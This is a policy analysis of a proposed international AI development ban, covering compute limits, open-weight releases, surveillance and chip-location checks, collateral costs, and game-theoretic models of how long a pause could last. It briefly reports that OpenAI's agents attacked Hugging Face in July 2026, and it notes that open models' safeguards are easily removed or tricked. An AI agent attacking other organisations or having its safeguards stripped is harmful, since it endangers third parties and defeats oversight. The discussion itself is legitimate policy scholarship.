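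The token limits are lower for larger models. They are about 210 billion and 2.1 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 4 billion and 41 billion for one with 405 billion. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, so its limits are about 45 billion and 450 billion tokens.

The limits also depend on the training method. Many people fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. This takes about four operations per parameter instead of six, which raises the limits for the 70-billion-parameter model to about 36 billion and 360 billion tokens.

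In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained on their scores. Generating the answers adds at least two operations per parameter for each token, but the draft does not specify whether to count these operations. If they count, the limits fall to about 18 billion and 180 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues give rough totals of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. These figures suggest that turning V3 into R1 took well over 10^23 FLOP, so the draft would have banned it.

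Open-source developers often build on each other's work, which creates another gap. If twelve groups trained the same model in turn, each using 9 × 10^21 FLOP, the total would exceed the ban's limit, though no group would have needed approval. The draft does not specify whether their runs count together. Counting them together would close the gap, but a small company would then need to know the full training history of any model it downloaded.

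### Earlier laws and proposals

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, shows why open-source developers worry about rules written for companies that control their models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Critics objected that developers cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers.

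Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also shifted responsibility for an adapted model to whoever adapted it, if that person used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent over $10 million. Using that much compute on a 70-billion-parameter model would require training it on about 71 trillion tokens. The compute threshold is 300 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans post-training.

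These changes resolved the objection about shutdowns, but the bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from smaller adaptations of their models. Meta and other opponents argued that this would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto therefore left open how much responsibility an open-weight developer should bear.

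The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence do not have to supply some of the technical documents the law otherwise requires. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

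European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could therefore be trained on another 5 trillion, about 20 times as many as the MIRI draft allows, before the person modifying it took on a provider's duties.

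In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. According to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, the agency found too little evidence to justify limits and wanted the government to monitor the risks so it could act later. That approach works only if officials notice a danger before a developer releases the model.

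The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports and also restricted exports of closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not of published weights. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer abroad, but not to publish them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this would encourage countries with limited access to American chips to publish their models. It added that this would be difficult in practice, because those countries would probably have to rent the computing power, and a cloud company could not be sure in advance that a customer would publish the result. The government never enforced the rule, so neither prediction was tested.

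### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted closed models, which made open ones more attractive. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models completely because screening users was too complicated. Around the same time the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the leading closed models on several tests.

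Attention then turned to Chinese open models, which some American politicians wanted to ban. In July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against restricting open weights. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models, and that the White House preferred to ban particular models rather than all of them.

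By September, lawmakers were working on measures with different aims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop unsafe models. For open weights, that power would help only before release. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

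China has also proposed controls. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft rules could restrict exports of core technology for models that were trained with 10^26 FLOP, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, the main suppliers of open models might have to keep their best ones closed.

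Late in the year, the US government had still not restricted Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder plan to make companies publicly disclose when they use them. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

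### The case for limiting releases

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user and correct a fault for everyone at once, but the developer of an open model can do none of this after release. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, usually with far less computation than the MIRI draft's approval threshold. The draft's post-training limits, which are designed to prevent large gains in capability, would therefore do little to prevent misuse of existing models.

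The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which unmodified Chinese open models were much easier than American models to trick into ignoring their rules. This weakness is specific to particular models and better training could reduce it, but developers cannot withdraw any open model once they have released it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models took about three months on average to match the overall level of the best closed models. If that gap persists, a government that restricts a dangerous closed model may have only a few months before anyone can download a similar one. The delay may be longer for the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from 2026, was far behind leading Western models on tests of cyber skills.

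A ban on large training runs would prevent open developers from catching up by training bigger models. The gap between open and closed models might then become permanent, unless companies published their closed models or someone stole them.

Testing before release could separate safer models from dangerous ones. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it adapted copies for misuse in biology and hacking and concluded that even these did not reach its "high" risk level. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. In return, they could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. Such tests cannot rule out dangerous uses that people discover years later.

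### What people would lose without open weights

Open weights let organisations use AI without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so neither the developer nor a cloud company sees its patients' records. It can also keep using the same model if the developer raises prices or closes down, or if a government orders a withdrawal like that of Fable 5.

Cost matters to many companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a November congressional report that found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so this figure is not a reliable measure of the whole market. But it also leaves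 out people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

Small companies say that losing open models would strengthen the largest AI companies. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter reported that nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey used open-weight models in their products. The signatories have a financial interest in cheap models, as do many of the large companies behind the other July letter, which sell chips and cloud services. Their argument could still be right, since competition usually lowers prices.

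Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial AI services, but these blocked the work. The Atlantic Council reports that the company then used a Chinese open model on its own computers.

Released weights also let independent auditors examine a model without its developer's cooperation. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre downloaded DeepSeek's models and examined them on its own machines. Safety researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and most who work outside the large companies can get weights only from open models.

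These benefits are strong arguments against a ban on possession like Miotti's. They are weaker against the MIRI draft, because hospitals, companies and auditors could keep the open models they already have. But those models would become outdated. A hospital could train its model on a few billion tokens about new medicines, but it could not download a much more capable replacement. Independent safety researchers might also spend decades studying open models that were weaker than the closed ones companies still ran, unless the law required those companies to give researchers access.

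## Surveillance and civil liberties

Inspectors can enforce a limit on chips mostly by watching equipment. To enforce a limit on research, they also have to learn what people are working on, and some ways of doing that are intrusive. Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblower protections to lie detectors. He left out the least promising ideas but warns that some of the 28 might still prove undesirable. Without safeguards, governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

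### Who the checks would watch

Scher groups his measures by purpose, such as finding secret projects. The table instead groups the main ones by who or what would be monitored, and adds a few from the MIRI draft.

| Target | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Chips | Location reports, records of what each chip does, locks that allow only approved models |
| Facilities | Inspections of data centres and chip factories, satellite images, electricity records |
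| Declared organisations | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff |
| Individual researchers | Interviews, employment checks, monitoring software on work devices, lie detectors |
| The public | Intelligence searches for unknown projects, stings on chip sellers, scanning of requests to AI models |

Declared organisations would include only those whose normal work resembles restricted research, such as AI companies that still run older models. In the strictest version, their staff would work in secure rooms without personal phones. Scher gives this arrangement the lowest priority among the measures for such organisations. He also puts lie detectors and stings at the bottom of his list of ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers come first, partly because they require little intrusion.

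Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. An interviewee's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. The observer might protect a Canadian researcher from a hostile foreign interviewer, but would not help a researcher who feared their own government. The draft does not mention a right to refuse an interview or to bring a lawyer.

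Scanning requests to AI models would affect the most people. Scher suggests it for models that could do restricted research, because a user could ask one for a better training method. Software would check every request and answer, and send suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Many AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses. If people sent a billion requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a million, reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent conversations every day, some of them containing medical or legal secrets. The MIRI draft would not need this check at first, because it leaves inference largely unrestricted.

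### From 5,000 people to tens of millions

The number of people under watch depends on whom the authorities consider capable of dangerous research. Scher and colleagues give several estimates:

- about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies;
- about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences;
- about a million employees of the main chip companies;
- millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

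The first figure is a rough estimate. The published contributor lists for six models total 2,708 names, and the drafters almost doubled that to account for companies that don't publish one. They expect to concentrate on the smaller groups, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to stop.

If each person had a half-day interview with one official every year, covering the 5,000 company staff would take about 11 full-time interviewers, the 70,000 conference attendees about 160, and ten million people more than 20,000. Interviews are therefore practical for people the authorities already know, but a new approach to AI might come from someone else. Scher and colleagues accept that such work might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. A government worried about missing them would have a reason to watch many more people,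 mostly students and programmers who had done nothing unusual.

### Why most people flagged would be innocent

Automated screening would cost less than interviews, but it would produce many false accusations, because violators would be rare. Suppose that 20 of the 70,000 conference attendees were secretly doing prohibited research. A screening system detects 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

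- **True alarms:** 20 × 0.80 = 16
- **False alarms:** 69,980 × 0.01 ≈ 700

Only about one in 45 people flagged would be guilty, and the screening would miss four violators. If the authorities repeated it every year and its errors fell on different people each time, about 6,700 innocent people would come under suspicion at least once in a decade.

These numbers are hypothetical, and real tests may be less accurate. In 2003 a National Research Council committee considered a lie-detector test of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It calculated that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. At that rate, screening the conference attendees would produce about 11,000 false alarms. Scher cites the committee's work and accepts that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but he thinks even a weak signal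 could prompt further investigation.

A second check with the same accuracy but independent errors would narrow the flagged group to about 13 guilty people and 7 innocent ones. But errors often have a common cause. A physicist doing legal work might trigger both a code scan and a chip-use monitor because she trains unusual models late at night.

Screening works better on people the authorities already have reason to suspect. If tips narrowed the search to 200 people, ten of them guilty, the original test would flag eight violators and about two innocent people. This is a good argument for relying on whistleblowers. Scher's model is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer the same share to people who report chip smuggling, according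 to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers from retaliating and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days.

Rewards can also encourage malicious or careless reports. The MIRI draft protects only people who report credible information in good faith, and it offers them and their families asylum. It omits cash rewards, partly because a government might object to other countries paying its citizens to inform on it.

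### Chips that report their location

Location checks watch equipment instead of people, so they seem less intrusive. The most widely discussed method uses the time that a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine cannot answer in its place.
3. The landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.
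4. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot be sped up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it might not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

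Low precision in locating chips helps protect privacy, since a 20-mile circle does not reveal anyone's address. It offers less protection if the authorities can match the chip's serial number to a sales record. A more private system would show inspectors only whether a chip was inside a permitted region and keep the location measurements secret.

### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location check for AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on whether that version made location checks mandatory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional summary that mentions mandatory location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원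 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that companies would not have had to install location tracking and could have relied on existing security practices.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that companies could also comply through inspections or sworn statements, and that the Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them.

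NVIDIA's position has shifted. In March 2026 an industry association it belongs to called the requirements "new, untested and potentially infeasible", according to Infobae's Spanish account. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says company representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came amid a scandal over the chief executive's relationship with an executive of a customer under investigation for smuggling.

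NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it collects data from servers but cannot change anything on them, and that it sends the data to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The part installed on the servers is open-source, so customers can check what it collects. But they have to trust their chip supplier with information about how they use their equipment. An independent operator would remove that conflict of interest. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software.

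### Switching chips off from a distance

A switch that disables chips remotely would be more powerful than a location check and more dangerous if abused. In August 2025 NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which points out that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the company was responding to claims by China's internet regulator about a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied the claims and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip for which the US government would have held spare keys. A researcher found in 1994 that users could defeat the system, and the government later abandoned it.

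NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding regulation, but its objection to a kill switch is reasonable, because anyone who stole control of the switch could disable thousands of machines at once. The objection does not apply to the Chip Security Act, which leaves chips running, but it would apply to a stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027. Infobae describes a system in which advanced processors need a licence to operate and must confirm that the licence is valid before they connect.

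The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among the checks that its technical body might adopt. The Executive Council could disable chips if inspectors could not verify that the chips' owner was complying. This would apply to covered clusters, which would include a hospital's 24 H100s for reading scans but not the GPU inside a scanner.

Chips could instead hold permits that let them work offline for a month. Nobody could then switch off a hospital's computers instantly, and a failed internet connection would not stop them. But someone breaking the ban could keep computing until the permit expired. In a month, 1,000 H100s at half speed could do a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, so large clusters would need shorter permits.

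### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The best-known philosophical case for extreme surveillance is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where the laws of physics make nuclear bombs easy to build from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not rely on controlling uranium, and among billions of people, a few would want to use the bombs.

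The argument has three steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, people may discover something that lets a small group cause enormous destruction.
2. Countries cannot now watch their citizens closely enough to stop every such group, or cooperate well enough to stop each other.
3. If the discovery cannot be prevented and people's motives remain as varied as they are now, civilisation would survive only with extremely effective policing, strong global governance or both.

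To illustrate preventive policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. He does not claim to be certain that the world is vulnerable, or recommend building this system now. He also accepts that a government creates a risk by building the means of totalitarian control, even if it never intends to use them.

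Critics doubt that surveillance would be safer than the risks it is meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), written before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could itself be a permanent catastrophe. Surveillance would help it find opponents, and no free country would remain to show its citizens an alternative. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Aeon in 2021, objected that people who give enormous weight to the distant future can come to see almost any present sacrifice as acceptable, and cited Bostrom's discussion of surveillance as an example.

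In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up inventions that help defenders, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, instead of giving a central authority more control. Scher and colleagues support such work but consider it insufficient. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers, and fear that defences against others would arrive too late.

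Governments can monitor AI development, as it is now done, by watching a few hundred large data centers instead of billions of people, so Bostrom's argument does not justify universal surveillance for AI. The argument would become relevant only if better methods let people build dangerous AI on a home computer.

### Whether surveillance changes lawful behaviour

People may avoid legal activities if they think the government is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. The articles were legal to read and covered subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30% soon after the revelations, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

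The study could not show why each reader stayed away, and interest in terrorism also changes with the news. But Penney found no similar fall in several comparison groups of articles. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, supports his explanation. It examined 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that after the revelations people searched less for words they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

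Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. In a 2013 survey by the writers' association PEN America, about one in six American writers reported having avoided a topic because of surveillance, but worried writers may have been more likely to respond. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found only small and mostly temporary increases in the use of privacy tools. People may therefore avoid a few sensitive subjects without otherwise changing how they use the internet.

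Under an AI prohibition, the closest equivalent would be a student who stops reading about optimisers, or a programmer who avoids asking a chatbot how models learn. Scientists would probably react more strongly than Wikipedia readers, since their jobs could depend on avoiding suspicion. Their reaction would also be harder to measure, because a researcher who never starts a project leaves no traffic data.

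### Whether unchecked AI is the greater threat to liberty

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A ban would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this.

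If superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, this is a good reason to prefer a ban with some surveillance to no ban, but it does not justify each check. A government that wants to give researchers lie-detector tests should have to show that the ban would be appreciably weaker without them. The reply is also less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

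A ban would not remove the danger of AI-assisted repression either. Governments could still run existing models, which can already read messages and search video on a scale human police could not match. The draft would also give two governments, one of them a one-party state, great influence over the world's computing.

The drafters cite as precedent the extensive surveillance that the United States already conducts, including of its own people. That precedent makes new checks more politically plausible, but it does not make them harmless. One programme that Snowden exposed had collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, in secret, for more than a decade. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the following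 year.

The drafters write that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable." If research restrictions failed to keep these machines from becoming capable of dangerous training, governments would have to choose between a weaker ban and surveillance that the drafters consider wrong.

Scher and colleagues propose a rule, effective on the first day of the agreement, that would require location tracking in any chip that receives a performance or security update. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, their owners would have to accept tracking or leave their computers open to attack. Scher and colleagues expect the tracking to work mainly against individuals, since a hostile government could probably defeat it. They could exempt consumer cards with little loss, or separate security updates from tracking.

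### Limits on the watchers

The proposals already include some safeguards. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections of suspected sites per country each year, and the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. This protects the United States and China best, because each can veto inspections on its own territory. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of homes and computers.

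National courts would impose limits too. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street and detected lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and normally required a warrant. American police would therefore probably need a warrant to scan a home for heat from hidden chips. Electricity records would help little, because 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

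The draft's protections are weakest for information that inspectors have already collected. Interview reports are supposed to keep sensitive details confidential as far as possible, but another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A Chinese researcher in Europe who mentioned political contacts in an interview could not be sure that the Chinese government would never learn of them. The drafters also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies under which even oversight bodies may need permission to see shared information, which would make abuses harder to discover.

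Bostrom describes an alternative in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use a surveillance system, and officials receive only the information they need for a particular decision. For an AI prohibition, software could check a researcher's code and report only whether it found a possible violation. A court outside the inspecting agency would have to approve any closer look. The law could also forbid employers and police from acting on an automated alert alone, require inspectors to delete data on people they clear, and make the authorities publish how many alerts were false.

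## Whether the collateral costs count against a ban

Most people who write about an AI prohibition, including its supporters, agree that it would burden people who are doing nothing dangerous. They disagree about whether this is a reason to reject it. The objection runs as follows:

1. A ban would impose collateral restrictions on chip owners, scientists, authors and open-source developers.
2. These restrictions are a large cost.
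3. They fall mostly on people who pose no danger.
4. A less restrictive measure would reduce the risk from AI by as much.
5. The ban is therefore unjustified.

The claim about a less restrictive measure matters most. If it is true, governments should choose that measure even if the ban's side effects are small. Even if it is false, the ban could be unjustified, because the extra safety might not be worth the extra burden. No milder rule would prevent as many road deaths as a ban on cars, yet few people would support banning cars. Whether the extra safety justifies the burden depends on how large the risk is, which the argument leaves out.

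### The case for accepting the costs

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would have substantial drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, opportunities for authoritarian abuse, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of secrets during inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. They also accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They support research limits reluctantly, hoping that nearly all the damage will be confined to AI.

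Scher and colleagues argue that no milder measure would work as well as a ban. They think licensing would fail because regulators, like companies, don't know how to make advanced AI safe. They also doubt that defensive technology would arrive in time. Some companies hope that AI systems will do the necessary safety research, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

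They call their case for research limits mainly descriptive: anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence has to stop the research that leads to it. If someone doubts that superintelligence is near or that it would be disastrous, this argument gives them no reason to restrict research.

In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), host Spencer Greenberg suggested that a ban might mean forgoing a superintelligent doctor in everyone's pocket. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said that this loss weighs on him. But his estimate of the chance that superintelligence goes very badly varies from day to day between about 25% and 75%, and he considers anything near 10% unacceptable. He compared the situation to boarding a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

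The comparison is incomplete because a ban might require society to give up a great deal, while a passenger who stays at home gives up little. A high risk also justifies a restriction only if the restriction would lower it. Bourgon himself called the slowdown of nuclear power a tragedy because society gave up a huge benefit without good reason. Critics can use this example to argue that people may overestimate a technology's dangers and then keep restricting it for decades.

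### The critics' best case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They favour resilience, meaning a better ability across society to notice harm, limit it and recover from it. In their view, restrictions on who may have powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. A ban's collateral restrictions could therefore add to the danger from AI, in addition to the harm they do directly.

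This is a strong argument for open research and widely available models, which help defenders find and fix problems. It is weaker if a single failure could be irreversible, because nobody could recover and learn from it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that ordinary controls can fail at a leading company, although the result was far from catastrophic.

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* take the danger more seriously but still reject the book's remedy or its reasoning. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the book's case depends on an inadequately defended assumption that AI's abilities will leap suddenly. If progress is gradual, researchers may be able to test safety methods on weaker systems and correct their mistakes. In a 2025 review, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the proposed ban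 extremely unlikely and potentially harmful if governments implemented it badly. Stopping the leading developers would let others catch up, so more competitors might be racing when the ban ended.

MIRI answers that the ban must apply everywhere at once. Such a ban would stop competitors from catching up if every important country complied. But scientists in complying countries would face the restrictions from the first day, even if the ban later failed because another country cheated.

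### Who pays under other designs

Other designs would shift the burden to different people. The table shows who would bear more of it under each design, and what would happen to a university laboratory with 12 H100s, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

| Design | Who would pay more | The laboratory with 12 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster limit of 8 H100-equivalents | Small laboratories and studios | Has to register its chips |
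| Wider research ban | AI researchers and sciences that borrow their methods | Keeps its chips but can test fewer ideas |
| Halt to AI chip production | Chip makers and, as chips wear out, all users of AI | Cannot buy new replacements |
| Destruction of AI chips | All users of AI and many other scientists | Loses its chips |
| Chips with built-in checks | Chip makers, and owners who lose privacy or control | May have to modify its chips |
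| Preparatory measures only | Small chip buyers now, and everyone if the danger is real | Keeps its chips but may have to rent in future |

A lower cluster limit and a wider research ban can partly substitute for each other, because governments will have to lower the limit if they leave research unrestricted. Widening the research ban shifts the burden from chip owners to people who study AI.

Scher and colleagues would consider halting AI chip production if governments could not monitor chip factories or prevent smuggling. Fewer chips would then go missing, but inspectors would still have to check that factories had stopped making them. AI chips typically last only a few years, so people would gradually lose the capacity to run even permitted models.

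Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the strongest protection against a country that suddenly broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Inspectors would also have far fewer computers to watch. The drafters chose monitoring instead because it lets people keep using AI, so some of the surveillance in their plan is needed only to allow that use. If the US government seized chips, it would have to compensate the owners, but a researcher whose subject became illegal would probably receive nothing because they would have lost no property.

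Built-in checks could let laboratories keep their chips on site with fewer inspections. Bourgon describes chips that need a new licence every month and run only permitted kinds of work. He says most of the technology exists, but the main challenge is making it tamper-resistant. One proposal would seal each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. That might suit a large data centre better than a laboratory that repairs its own machines.

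Barnett recommends preparatory measures that would not halt AI development. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making in few countries, make AI companies report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He expects the costs of these measures to be relatively small today. But some would fall on people who pose no danger, such as small buyers, whose direct purchases of chips he suggests limiting while encouraging them to rent computing power instead.

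He argues that waiting would make later restrictions more intrusive, because inspectors would have to find more scattered chips and might also have to monitor inference. A critic could answer that the same preparations would make it easier to impose a ban that turned out to be unnecessary.

### How long an agreement could last

A halt of a few months would do little harm to most scientists. A halt lasting decades would deprive other sciences of more and more discoveries they could have used, and experienced researchers would leave the field. A longer halt would also give people more time to make AI safe, but the second decade may reduce the risk less than the first.

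Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades, since governments could always end it early. Bourgon describes such an agreement as a stopgap for perhaps 10 or 20 years and doubts it could work for 50, because people would find ways to train AI with less computing power.

Rival governments might abandon the agreement sooner. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Each prefers a mutual pause to an open race but would gain most by secretly continuing while the other waited. Gan gives these outcomes illustrative values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 respectively. The agreement then weakens in five steps:

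1. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond.
2. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so cheating becomes faster. After a year of the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7.
3. To deter cheating, monitoring must be intensive enough to detect it at an average rate of ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w*, or about 0.383 ÷ *w*, times a month. Here *w* is the number of months available to respond.
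4. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, that buys a rate of at most 0.056 a month.
5. The required rate reaches that maximum when *w* falls to about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, deterring cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
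|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Responding to cheating takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

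A greater danger from AI does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. Gan also tried a scenario in which a race ends in catastrophe about 80% of the time, and found that cooperation was sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. When the chance of catastrophe in a race was about 28%, cooperation lasted only a few days because the countries gained too little from it to justify enough monitoring.

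The model includes what governments spend on monitoring but not the burden on the people they monitor. One could include collateral restrictions by raising the cost of pausing, which Gan sets at 0.2. If they doubled it to 0.4, cooperation would end before month four under the same formulas. A government that cared about these burdens would therefore have more reason to leave the agreement, and reducing them might help the agreement last.

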